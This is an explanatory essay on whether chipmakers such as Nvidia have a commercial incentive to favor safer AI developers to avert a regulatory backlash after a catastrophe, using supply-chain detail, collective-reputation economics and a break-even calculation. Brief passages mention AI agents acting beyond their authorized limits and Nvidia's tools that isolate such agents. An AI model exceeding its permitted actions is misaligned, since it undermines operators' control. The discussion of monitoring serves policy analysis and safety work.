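# Would fear of regulation after an AI disaster lead chipmakers to favor safer buyers?

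## Who makes AI chips, who buys them and how a supplier can favor some buyers

AI chips are the processors that train and run AI models. Most go into data centers, where a company may link tens of thousands to train one large model. Chipmakers, the companies that design or manufacture these processors, have had more orders than they could fill since at least early 2024, so they have to decide who receives chips, how many and when. The industry calls this allocation.

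Some people who study AI policy think chipmakers have a commercial reason to consider safety when deciding which customers get chips. They worry about an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by an AI system or its misuse that does enough harm to change national politics. Governments might respond with rules that shrink the market for AI chips, and chipmakers would lose sales for years. A chipmaker that expects this could try to lower the odds by favoring safer buyers, meaning customers whose practices make a catastrophe less likely than their rivals' would with the same chips. Other people doubt this reason is strong enough to change what any company does. Both sides can cite the US nuclear industry, where new reactor orders ended around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

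### From the lithography machine to the AI model

AI chips are made with machines from ASML, a Dutch company, that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The policy analyst Paul Scharre (2024) points out in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* that ASML is the world's only producer of these machines. Its buyers include TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. In September 2024, when Scharre wrote, the chips used for the most advanced AI models all came from Taiwan.

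Nvidia, the best-known AI chip designer, sells finished chips and whole server systems but doesn't run its own chip factories. In an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the production steps. Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC. TSMC makes the processors and the switches that connect them, then packages the processors with fast memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan assembles the processors and switches into racks.

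AMD sells chips that compete directly with Nvidia's. Broadcom sells design work and components to large companies that want a custom chip. Google has its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which it uses in its data centers and rents to outside customers. In the fuller transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, Patel says that arguably two of the top three models, Claude and Gemini, were trained on TPUs. Gemini is Google's own model, while Claude belongs to Anthropic, a rival that is also a TPU customer. So, unlike Nvidia, Google is choosing between its own AI division and its competitors when it decides who gets TPUs.

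The cloud companies come next. The largest, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, buy AI chips in bulk and sell computing time on them. Smaller "AI clouds" such as CoreWeave do much the same with a narrower range of services. The frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are at the end of the chain. These companies train the most capable models and sell access to them, using chips they rent from clouds or obtain themselves. Nvidia now gets nearly all its revenue from data centers. For the quarter to October 25, 2026, it reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue out of a total of $115.8 billion.

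Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). By comparison, the paper notes, each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control through the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield and Scharre both see this as an opportunity for governments to regulate AI by regulating a few suppliers. The commercial argument instead concerns a supplier that acts for its own reasons before any government tells it to.

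A supplier can favor some developers more easily the closer it is to them. ASML is several steps away. Asked whether he goes to ASML directly to ask for more machines, Huang answered that if he could convince TSMC, ASML would be convinced too. TSMC sells to chip designers, which sell to everyone else. Even Nvidia often has another company between itself and the people who will train a model. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) divides its customers into direct ones, including distributors, server manufacturers, cloud companies and some AI developers, and indirect ones, who buy through the direct customers. A supplier that wants to judge the developer therefore has to find out who the end customer is, not just who bought the chips from it. For example, customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of Nvidia's $96.2 billion in revenue that quarter, but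 Nvidia cautions that the end customer may be somewhere else, and many of these buyers are presumably manufacturers that build servers for American companies.

### How a supplier favors a buyer

A chipmaker's favor is valuable to buyers only while chips are scarce. In April 2026 a single Nvidia chip cost over $30,000, and according to Fortune (2026) there were too few even for Nvidia's own research teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described dividing up chips inside his company as "pain and suffering." Huang told Patel that demand then exceeded supply, but that no bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years. Patel replied that some of his other guests say the opposite. If Huang is right, each shortage gives chipmakers power over their buyers for two or three years at most.

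During a shortage, the simplest way to favor a buyer is to move it up the queue. Nvidia has said little publicly about how its queue works. In his interview with Patel, Huang said Nvidia allocates chips first come, first served, according to Amanda Liang's *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder* (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's type of chip). A buyer's place depends on when its purchase order arrived and whether its data center is ready, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder* (2026). A repost on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, adds the customer's forecast of its own demand. None of these criteria concerns safety, but they leave room for judgment, because someone at Nvidia has to decide whether a half-finished building counts as ready and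 whether a forecast is believable.

A supplier can also give one buyer the first chips of a new generation. In April 2024, Huang delivered the first server with Nvidia's H200 chips to OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). The delivery was mostly a gesture, since one server makes little difference to a company that trains on tens of thousands of chips. Early delivery on a larger scale would give a buyer months of training on better hardware than a rival has.

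The number of chips a supplier delivers at once matters because frontier training takes so many. In 2024, Elon Musk planned to buy 50,000 H200s. A supplier could deliver 30,000 of them one year and the rest the next without refusing the sale, but the buyer would have a smaller cluster in the meantime. Suppliers already trim orders for ordinary commercial reasons. Huang said on a February 2024 earnings call that Nvidia tries "to allocate fairly, and to avoid allocating unnecessarily" (Robison, 2024).

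The standard way to ration a scarce good is to raise its price, but Nvidia says it does not do this. Huang told Patel that other chip companies change their prices when demand rises and that Nvidia never has. If the price stays below what the keenest buyer would pay, a place near the front of the queue is a benefit the buyer does not pay for. A chipmaker can also move one buyer ahead of another at the same price without losing revenue, as long as the buyer who drops back is willing to wait. But a discount for safer buyers would reduce its revenue on every chip it sold them.

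Credit has become a large part of how Nvidia deals with its customers. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an affiliate of OpenAI, more than Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that had just ended. The affiliate is to rent about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, owned by the developer SB Energy. Nvidia must pay if the affiliate defaults in certain ways. The site is leased in parts, and the guarantee for each part generally takes effect when its lease begins. The first is due to start in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. The guaranteed amount shrinks over the 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. A landlord who would hesitate to build for a young company with heavy spending can rely on Nvidia's balance sheet, so the guarantee may determine whether the data center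 is built.

Nvidia also buys shares in its customers. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent more than $70 billion on shares of partners and customers in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia's cash-flow statement shows a further $42.4 billion of equity purchases over the following six months. Critics call some of these deals circular because Nvidia invests in customers, such as OpenAI and CoreWeave, that buy its chips.

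A supplier could add a safety condition most easily through contract terms. In exchange for the Ohio guarantees, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia has thus already obtained a promise about what a customer does inside a data center for years after the sale. A promise to let outside testers examine each new model would be different and harder to enforce, but it could go into the same kind of contract. Nvidia also has less restrictive arrangements, in which it sells equipment to AI clouds and agrees to rent computing capacity back from them, but the clouds can withdraw that capacity and sell it to someone who pays more. Having a customer from the start makes the purchase less risky for the cloud.

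All this describes Nvidia under Huang, who resigned in November 2026, according to the company. Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company for now. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity at $390 billion in her first quarterly results, up from $279 billion three months earlier. These commitments also help Nvidia win favor with its own suppliers. Huang said suppliers invest in capacity for Nvidia rather than for another company because they know Nvidia can buy what they make and sell it on.

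### Signs of a safer buyer

A chipmaker that wanted to favor safer buyers would need a way to identify them from outside. It could start with a developer's published safety framework, which says what dangerous abilities the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. It could also ask for outside audits and check the developer's record of incidents, such as model thefts, harmful uses and systems doing things their operators had not authorized.

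Proposals for government regulation contain more detailed versions of the same checks. Belfield suggests that regulators might come to require a risk assessment before each frontier training run, perhaps a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare for their plants. Developers would also have to meet security standards, open their data centers to audits and share safety test results, and independent bodies would eventually run their own tests. Governments could make access to the newest chips depend on meeting these requirements. A chipmaker could ask its customers for the same documents, though it could not compel an honest answer the way a regulator can.

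An older proposal is much less demanding. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind, said in 2023 that the US should require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House that July. Those companies had promised to test their models rigorously before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways of revealing AI-generated content. Gordon (2023) reported in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption* that Nvidia declined to comment. A chipmaker could very easily check whether a buyer had signed, but could not have used this to choose between Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which all had.

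A security standard can also be too strict to help a chipmaker choose between buyers. The research organization RAND grades the security of AI developers on five levels. At level three a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level five it should hold out against the most capable states. Belfield wrote that no company met level three in 2024, so a chipmaker that insisted on it would have had no buyers to favor.

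Each sign also measures something a little different from risk. A safety framework records intentions, and the company that wrote it can revise it after the chips arrive. An audit covers only the systems that existed at the time, while the chips stay in use for years. The incident record is probably the most problematic of the three. A developer that monitors its systems closely and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that hardly looks, so a supplier that counted incidents would penalize the more careful developer. Developers would also have a reason to report less if their place in the queue depended on the count. Cloud companies are harder to judge because they rent to many developers, and even a careful cloud company may rent to a careless developer.

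The definition of a safer buyer compares two customers with the same chips, but the favored customer ends up with more. It can then train a more capable model, which may be more dangerous overall even if the customer is careful. A chipmaker would have to guess whether that care outweighs the risk from the extra capability, because none of the signs above settles the question.

### The argument as five claims

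The commercial case for favoring safer buyers is a chain of five claims:

1. An AI catastrophe is possible.
2. Governments would react to it with a regulatory backlash, that is, with rules stricter than those they would otherwise have adopted.
3. Those rules would reduce demand for AI chips.
4. A chipmaker that favored safer buyers would make the catastrophe less likely.
5. The gain to that chipmaker would exceed what it spent.

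The argument fails if any one of the five is false. Suppose strict rules follow a catastrophe, but they require more testing of AI models, which takes a great many chips. Demand might then hold up, and the chipmaker would have had little to fear. Or suppose demand would collapse, but every buyer the chipmaker turns away gets equivalent chips elsewhere. The chipmaker has then given up sales without making the world safer.

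The claim about gain and cost can be false even when the other four are true, because it concerns one company's accounts. It can be written as a simple inequality. Let *d* be the amount by which favoring safer buyers lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *q* the probability that a backlash follows if one happens, and *L* the profit that the chipmaker would lose under the new rules, in today's money. Let *C* be the cost of favoring safer buyers, including lost sales, discounts and the staff who assess customers. Acting pays if

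*d* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

If *d*, *q* or *L* is zero, the left side is zero and any cost is too much. If all three are above zero, the answer depends on their size. *L* counts only this chipmaker's own losses. Its competitors keep whatever they save because the catastrophe did not happen, although they paid nothing toward preventing it.

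## The argument that a chipmaker gains by supplying safer developers

The argument for favoring safer buyers depends on an AI catastrophe hurting developers that did nothing wrong. If it hurt only the developer that caused it, a chipmaker would have little to fear, because it would lose one customer and, during a shortage, could easily sell the spare chips to others. Economists explain how such damage spreads through collective reputation. When outsiders can't see how each member of a group behaves, they judge every member partly by the group's record.

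### How one company's accident costs its rivals

The economist Jean Tirole built an early formal model of this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993). In the model, some sellers never cheat, some always do, and opportunists weigh what they would gain by cheating now against the trust they would lose later. Buyers only sometimes learn that a seller has cheated before. A buyer who has heard nothing bad has to guess whether the seller will cheat from how common cheating is in the whole group.

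This can settle in two ways. If most sellers are honest, buyers trust a clean record, so the opportunists keep theirs clean. If cheating is common, buyers who see a clean record suspect they just haven't heard about the cheating yet. Opportunists then gain nothing from a good record, so they cheat, and the buyers turn out to be right. Both outcomes depend on buyers knowing something about each seller but not everything. Buyers who knew everything wouldn't need to judge a seller by the group, and sellers would have no reason to behave well if buyers could learn nothing about them.

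Tirole then considers a single bad year in which every opportunist cheats. Under some conditions, trust never returns. The sellers who cheated already have bad records, so they keep cheating. Buyers can't tell newcomers from the old sellers, so newcomers would have to stay honest for too long before being trusted to make it worthwhile. In the published version, Tirole (1996) describes them as suffering from the "original sin of their elders." Applied to AI, this would mean that a chipmaker's losses could outlast the developer that caused them. But distrust persists in the model because the newcomers also cheat. AI developers might become far more careful after a disaster, and in the model a long enough run of honest newcomers restores trust.

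Tirole's groups are mostly made up of people, such as the workers in a company. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King apply the idea to the companies in an industry and add a reason for shared losses that has little to do with reputation. Regulators find it easier to write one rule for an industry than one for each company, and they often can't tell who was at fault. For example, the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't work out which of them had contributed. An AI backlash might well work like this, since a law on training large models would apply to careful and careless developers alike.

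Barnett and King also tested whether accidents hurt other companies. For 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, they compared how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the following days with what investors would normally have expected. The harm to other companies grew after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and shrank after the industry set up its own safety program. This suggests that a disaster makes an industry more sensitive to later, smaller accidents. It is weaker evidence about how the disaster itself affects other companies, because they left Bhopal out of the 92 as too extreme.

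When one company's accident hurts the whole industry, each company has a reason to want the others to be careful but only a weak reason to be careful itself. *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects* (Baniak and Grajzl, 2012) analyzes this choice in an industry of identical companies. Each can pay to remove its own risk of an accident, and every accident causes losses for all of them. A company compares the cost of the precaution with what it expects to save, including any damages it would have had to pay, and ignores what its rivals would save.

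Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of an accident, and any accident costs each of the five 20. A developer can remove its own risk for 5, but doing so saves it only 2 on average (10% of 20), while saving the five together 10. Each therefore skips the precaution and all five end up worse off, which is known as the free-rider problem. The problem would disappear if an accident cost each developer more than 50, because each would then save more than 5 by removing its own risk.

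### An "AI Three Mile Island"

Cristian Trout applies this reasoning to frontier developers in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup with an obvious interest in the remedy the article proposes, although the company did not fund the research.

Trout doesn't think collective reputation matters much for everyday faults in consumer products. Customers can check how often a chatbot makes things up, and reviewers complain publicly about bad code. Rare disasters are different because customers have no track record for comparing developers. Trout therefore turns to nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 each brought a backlash against the country's whole nuclear industry, and US operators began policing each other after Three Mile Island. An AI developer that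 cut corners would keep the gains and leave most of the harm to its competitors. At worst, Trout writes, the industry could collapse into a new "AI winter," a long period of little funding or interest, and consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

Even well-meaning developers could cause a disaster, because of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several developers each decide alone whether a system is safe to release, the most overconfident one decides for everybody. If each has a 1% chance of releasing something disastrous by honest mistake, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% with three independent developers and nearly 10% with ten. A chipmaker that took this seriously would worry about how many developers it equips for frontier training as well as how careful each one is. But a supplier would usually rather have many customers than depend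 on a few powerful ones.

Trout wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that the developers own together. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect its customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the riskiest. Trout expects this could raise developers' profits as well as their safety, by preserving public trust.

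Making companies share the cost of accidents may not be enough to prevent them, though. In 1975 Congress changed the law so that, after a major accident, US nuclear operators would have to cover each other's losses above a certain amount. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years later. The chipmaker argument may have the same weakness, since a chipmaker's loss would also come only after the disaster, and would be harder to foresee than a payment set by law.

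People who advise governments make a similar argument about national interest. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that one large AI disaster could undermine public trust, stall innovation and leave the US behind its competitors. It cites statistical work that associates Three Mile Island with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, though that association doesn't show how much of the decline the accident caused. CNAS wants the US government to prevent such a disaster and opposes heavy regulation based on speculative fears. A chipmaker could agree with both positions, but the commentary gives no company a reason to act alone.

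### Why a supplier might care more than its customers

Trout writes about developers and insurers. No published work seems to make the full argument about chipmakers, so the version here is reconstructed from the research on shared reputation and the chipmaker's place in the supply chain.

In the five-developer example, one chipmaker now supplies them all. If any developer has an accident, all five cut their orders and the chipmaker loses 60. Removing the risk at one developer saves the chipmaker 6 (10% of 60) and costs 5, so the chipmaker would pay for the precaution itself, even though no developer would. It would not pay if its loss were under 50. An accident at one developer also hurts the others, but the chipmaker loses three times as much as each of them because all five cut their orders.

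A chipmaker also has less reason than a developer to take risks to win. Trout describes developers as racing for market share, so one that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival. Nvidia sells to both OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026), so it can earn money whichever of them is ahead. But it isn't neutral, because it owns shares in some customers and has guaranteed lease payments for an OpenAI affiliate. It could lose money directly if it withheld chips from a company it had backed.

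Developers may also care too little about the worst outcomes because they can only lose what they have. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it could ever pay for. A disaster just large enough to bankrupt such a company is as bad for its owners as one ten times larger. A chipmaker, however, would probably survive a customer's disaster and have to live with the resulting regulations for years.

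Tirole's account of companies and their workers suggests how a chipmaker could use its position. Car buyers don't know who built their car, so they judge the brand. The manufacturer knows more about its workers and can fire the careless ones. Workers who would rather not make the effort will do so only if the job is valuable enough, and getting caught is likely enough, to outweigh the effort they would save. Developers would certainly value continued access to scarce chips sold for less than they would pay. But careless developers would be harder to catch, because a carmaker hears from customers when its cars break down, while a developer's poor safety practices may not show until something goes badly wrong.

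The public rarely sees the products of companies early in a supply chain, and Baniak and Grajzl quote earlier research suggesting that such companies may face fewer boycotts as a result. A chipmaker would therefore lose money mainly through its customers' orders, so it would have an interest in safety only to the extent that new rules would affect those orders.

The same model implies that a chipmaker could pay for one company's precautions without making the industry safer. Baniak and Grajzl assume that each further accident damages an industry more than the last one did. A company's own precautions are then more valuable to it when more of its rivals are careless, so even identical companies can end up split between careful and careless. If a chipmaker pays for precautions at one of the careless companies, the industry becomes safer at first, but one of the careful companies then drops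 its own precautions because they are no longer worth the cost. The number of careless companies returns to where it began. The chipmaker could avoid this by setting the same condition for every buyer, which is a much bigger step than helping a favorite.

Economists have begun to model safety along the AI supply chain, but not yet from the chipmaker's perspective. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) examines one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses. The provider first decides how much to spend on the model's safety. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses do their own safety training before competing for customers. The accidents considered are ones like a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking.

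Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. This differs from the free-rider result because Tsoy assumes that each business pays for its own accidents, while a shared-reputation model assumes that they all pay. The provider may spend too little, since its spending helps every business that uses its model but it gets only part of the benefit back through fees. The businesses would be willing to pay together for more safety, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

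The model leaves out catastrophes, as Tsoy says, and has no chip supplier. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has no chip supplier either, since it considers only companies that make general-purpose models and specialists that adapt them. A chipmaker would probably find it even harder to get its money back than Tsoy's provider does, because the provider can at least charge more for a safer model, whereas chips are no safer when careful people own them. The benefit of a smaller chance of catastrophe also goes to everyone, including people who never buy a chip.

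### The break-even test

The condition *d* × *q* × *L* > *C* also applies to a single year. Favoring safer buyers pays in a given year if the reduction in that year's probability of a catastrophe, times the present value of the profit a backlash would destroy, exceeds that year's cost. This version omits *q* because it assumes a backlash would certainly follow a catastrophe. Present value is what future money is worth today, after reducing it by a yearly percentage called the discount rate.

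All the numbers in the following example are invented. A chipmaker earns 100 a year. A catastrophe would bring rules that take away 40 of that every year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, the first year's 40 is worth 36.4 today and the tenth year's only 15.4. The ten years together come to

40 × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ 246.

Favoring safer buyers lowers the probability of a catastrophe that year by half a percentage point, from 2% to 1.5%. The expected gain is 0.005 × 246, or about 1.2% of annual profit. This is the break-even cost, the most the chipmaker could spend that year without losing money on the policy. For a company that earned $100 billion a year, it would be about $1.2 billion.

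Whether the break-even amount of $1.2 billion is a lot depends on how the chipmaker favors safer developers. A team that studies a few dozen large buyers would cost a tiny fraction of that, and reordering the queue can cost almost nothing. But turning away a customer who brings in 5% of profit would cost four times the break-even amount in a year if nobody else took the chips. The argument is therefore strongest for small changes in the queue during a shortage and weakest for outright refusals when chips are plentiful.

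The table shows what happens when one number in the example changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.23 |
| Probability falls from 2% to 1% | 2.46 |
| Probability falls from 2% to 1.9% | 0.25 |
| Probability falls from 2% to 1.99% | 0.02 |
| Rules take away all 100 a year | 3.07 |
| Rules take away 20 a year | 0.61 |
| Rules last 20 years | 1.70 |
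| Discount rate is 5% | 1.54 |
| Only half of catastrophes bring a backlash | 0.61 |

The reduction in probability matters most because people could reasonably disagree about it by the largest factor. It could be a full percentage point or a hundredth of one, which would put the break-even cost anywhere from 2.5 to 0.02. Halving the yearly loss would have the same effect as halving the reduction in probability, but the chipmaker can't lose more than its whole profit to the rules, and losing all of it would raise the break-even cost only two and a half times. If the lost 40 a year never came back, the break-even cost would rise only to 2.0. The break-even cost would be lower if the chief executive looked only a few years ahead and so counted less of the 246, if rivals shared the market and kept part of the profit saved, or if refused buyers found chips elsewhere, which would shrink the half-point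 reduction.

The starting probability of 2% hardly matters by itself. A fall from 10% to 9.5% gives the same result in this calculation, so people who think a catastrophe is likely don't automatically have a stronger case for acting. At very high probabilities their case is somewhat weaker, because the calculation counts a catastrophe avoided this year as avoided for good, when in a very dangerous world it would probably happen a year or two later anyway. Correcting for this changes the result little at 2% a year but a lot at 20%.

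The argument depends most on how much supplying safer developers would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. A chipmaker can at least roughly estimate the profit it would lose to regulation, using its order book and the effects of regulation on other industries. But no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so there is no record of how often they occur. Even a long record would not be enough, because the chipmaker would need to know how many fewer catastrophes there would have been if it had sent its chips to different buyers.

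The chipmaker can still ask how large a reduction would justify the spending. Spending 1 a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.4 percentage points (1 divided by 246). Spending 0.1 requires a reduction of about 0.04 points, or one catastrophe avoided in roughly 2,500 years. A manager might believe that a modest change in the queue could achieve the smaller reduction, but would have no data to show a skeptical board.

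## The opposing views and Nvidia's stated position

Some people who doubt that chipmakers will favor safer buyers expect chip sales to survive whatever rules follow a disaster, so that *L*, the profit at stake, would be close to zero. Others accept that a chipmaker has a lot to lose but think it can protect itself more cheaply than by choosing among its customers. A third objection is that, as a matter of principle, a company selling general-purpose equipment shouldn't judge what its customers do with it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made statements that support all three objections. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks after he resigned, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

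### Rules might change who buys chips, not how many

A ban on training larger models wouldn't by itself make AI chips worthless, because a developer that bought chips to train its next model could use them to run its current one for paying customers. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that if AI development froze that day, people would be using perhaps 5–10% of the value they could get from it, according to TechRadar's *'We're going through a new industrial revolution'* (2026). If he is right, the value people get from existing models could grow ten- to twentyfold without a better one. But Amodei was talking about value, not chips, and his company sells access to those models.

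A shortage also protects sales from new rules. If a chipmaker can produce 100 chips and has orders for 150, rules could eliminate a third of those orders and it would still sell every chip, only to different buyers. In October, Huang said demand for AI infrastructure would exceed the supply of components for years to come, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*. But the protection lasts only as long as the shortage, which he estimated in April at two or three years at most, and rules could last much longer.

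Rules could even add to demand, because they might require more monitoring as well as more testing, and AI systems can do much of the monitoring. Huang made a similar point in the October interview, though he wasn't discussing rules after a disaster. He said the industry should speed up the development of monitoring technology, that "AI is that monitor," and that it should therefore speed up AI.

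Investors seem less sure that restraint is harmless. On September 12 Amodei published an essay proposing that the industry slow down. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%, and US technology stocks slumped over worries about slower spending, according to NDTV's *"Hoax": Nvidia CEO Puts Trump on Phone While Downplaying Dangers Of AI*. No law had passed, and President Trump publicly opposed a slowdown. Investors who believed that restraint only changes who buys chips would have had little reason to sell. One day's trading is thin evidence, and Nvidia's share price depends on future growth, so it can fall on news that doesn't affect current sales. Still, the fall counts somewhat against the view that demand would come through a real backlash unharmed.

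### Cheaper ways to protect chip sales

The condition *d* × *q* × *L* > *C* compares favoring safer buyers with doing nothing, but a chipmaker has other options. It can pay for safety research or sell tools that monitor AI systems, which might make a catastrophe less likely without requiring it to turn away any orders. It can also reassure the public and oppose new rules. That might reduce *q*, the chance that a backlash follows a catastrophe, or make the rules milder, but it wouldn't make a catastrophe less likely. Nvidia did all of this in 2026, although Huang hasn't described it as an alternative to choosing customers.

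In March, someone at Nvidia's technology conference asked Huang how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He said it was good to warn people about what AI can do, but that "scaring is less good," according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). In July, he called the idea of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense." On September 10, he told a Goldman Sachs conference that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, which reports the July and September remarks, points out that Huang also has a commercial interest, since fewer restrictions on AI mean more chip sales.

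By then the alarm was coming from Nvidia's own customers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned, warning that AI could soon destroy humanity, and Amodei's essay followed within days. On September 14, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Huang said AI labs could slow down without the government. He described pausing and pacing as voluntary steps for labs to take "if they feel that their company is out of control," as quoted in Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*. Trump phoned him while he was on stage and called the dangers a hoax. Huang agreed, NDTV reports, but also called Coxon courageous for speaking up.

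Huang repeated the advice at Dreamforce the next day, saying that companies should run as fast as they can and pause if a product isn't going to be safe. He also saw no need for new laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

Amodei had argued that US antitrust rules make it hard for rival labs to coordinate on safety without government support. Huang later said on CNBC that antitrust exemptions for that purpose were completely unnecessary, according to *«Нам не нужны новые законы»* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Without new regulation or coordination, developers still face the free-rider problem.

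A few days later, Huang told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero and that "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." He added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe, The Free Press Journal reports. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, treats this as the opposite of what Huang had said about pausing (he said it at the All-In Summit on September 14, not in August as the headline has it). The two statements are compatible if he means that each company should go at full speed until it decides for itself that something is wrong. In the full interview, he said that existing laws could police AI and that new ones should wait until there was a clear gap (Whiteside, *How Jensen Huang sees AI safety, innovation*).

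Huang's estimate of a zero chance that the world ends by 2030 doesn't show how likely he thinks a much smaller disaster is, and a much smaller one could be enough to bring strict rules that affect chip sales. A chief executive who saw no risk of that either would have no reason to spend money on reducing it.

On September 29, Nvidia and five AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so Huang could support it and still oppose new laws.

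Hsiao (2026), in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, observed that the strongest case for restraint was now coming from the companies building frontier AI, and one of the sharpest rebuttals from Nvidia, which sells them chips. This is the opposite of what the commercial argument implies, since the chipmaker should have more to lose from a disaster than any one developer. One explanation is that a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales soon, while a catastrophe might reduce them later or never. Another is that Huang doesn't believe the warnings. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang is talking in his own interest but is also a genuine optimist.

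Reassurance may not work. Gordon thought Huang's account of AI was losing ground to fear and would be more credible if he acknowledged and answered people's concerns. Reassurance could also fail when a chipmaker most needs it. A reassured public may accept light regulation while nothing goes wrong, but after a disaster few legislators would want advice from an executive who had told them not to worry.

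One attraction of monitoring tools is that they bring in money. In late September Nvidia introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One part, OpenShell, is open-source software that limits what an agent may do. Another, Sentry, runs on Nvidia's BlueField-4 chips. Nvidia claims Sentry can isolate, within milliseconds, an agent that breaks those limits, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026) reports that in December Huang urged companies to give agents the fewest permissions they need, monitor them continuously and test them against attacks in simulated environments.

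Nvidia has a commercial reason to care about AI safety even if no disaster occurs. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, Nvidia reasons that businesses are holding back from using agents because they don't trust them, not because the agents can't do the work. If businesses trusted agents more, they would use more of them, and Nvidia would sell more chips. But a monitoring tool protects only the companies that use it, and careless developers are presumably the least likely to do so. Nvidia could require such tools as a condition of sale, but it would then be favoring safer buyers.

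On October 14, Nvidia promised UK researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of agents. Most of it is for the wider research community, with a share for Imperial College London and for two labs led by the University of Oxford and University College London. British cloud companies that partner with Nvidia will provide the access. As of mid-October, Nvidia had not chosen the companies or agreed on commercial terms, so the cost to Nvidia is uncertain.

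Even at full value, this is a small sum for Nvidia, which took in roughly $50 million an hour in its latest quarter. But a small reduction in risk would be enough to justify spending it. If the company in the earlier invented example earned $100 billion a year, spending $50 million a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability of a catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points. If nobody else bought the chips, refusing a customer who brings in 5% of profit would have to lower that probability by about two percentage points, the entire risk in the example, to pay for itself.

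Paying for research therefore looks far better than refusing a large customer, but not clearly better than making small changes to the queue, which might cost no more. A chipmaker can also do both, and the research might help it decide who moves up the queue, since better tests for dangerous behavior would make it easier to tell which developers are careful.

### Whether a chipmaker should judge its customers

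On the day of the UK announcement, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang in London whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied. He said he would talk to the customer first, because Nvidia doesn't run other people's companies. He also said there was a limit to how far Nvidia would judge what customers did with its "general-purpose" technology, according to The Business Times.

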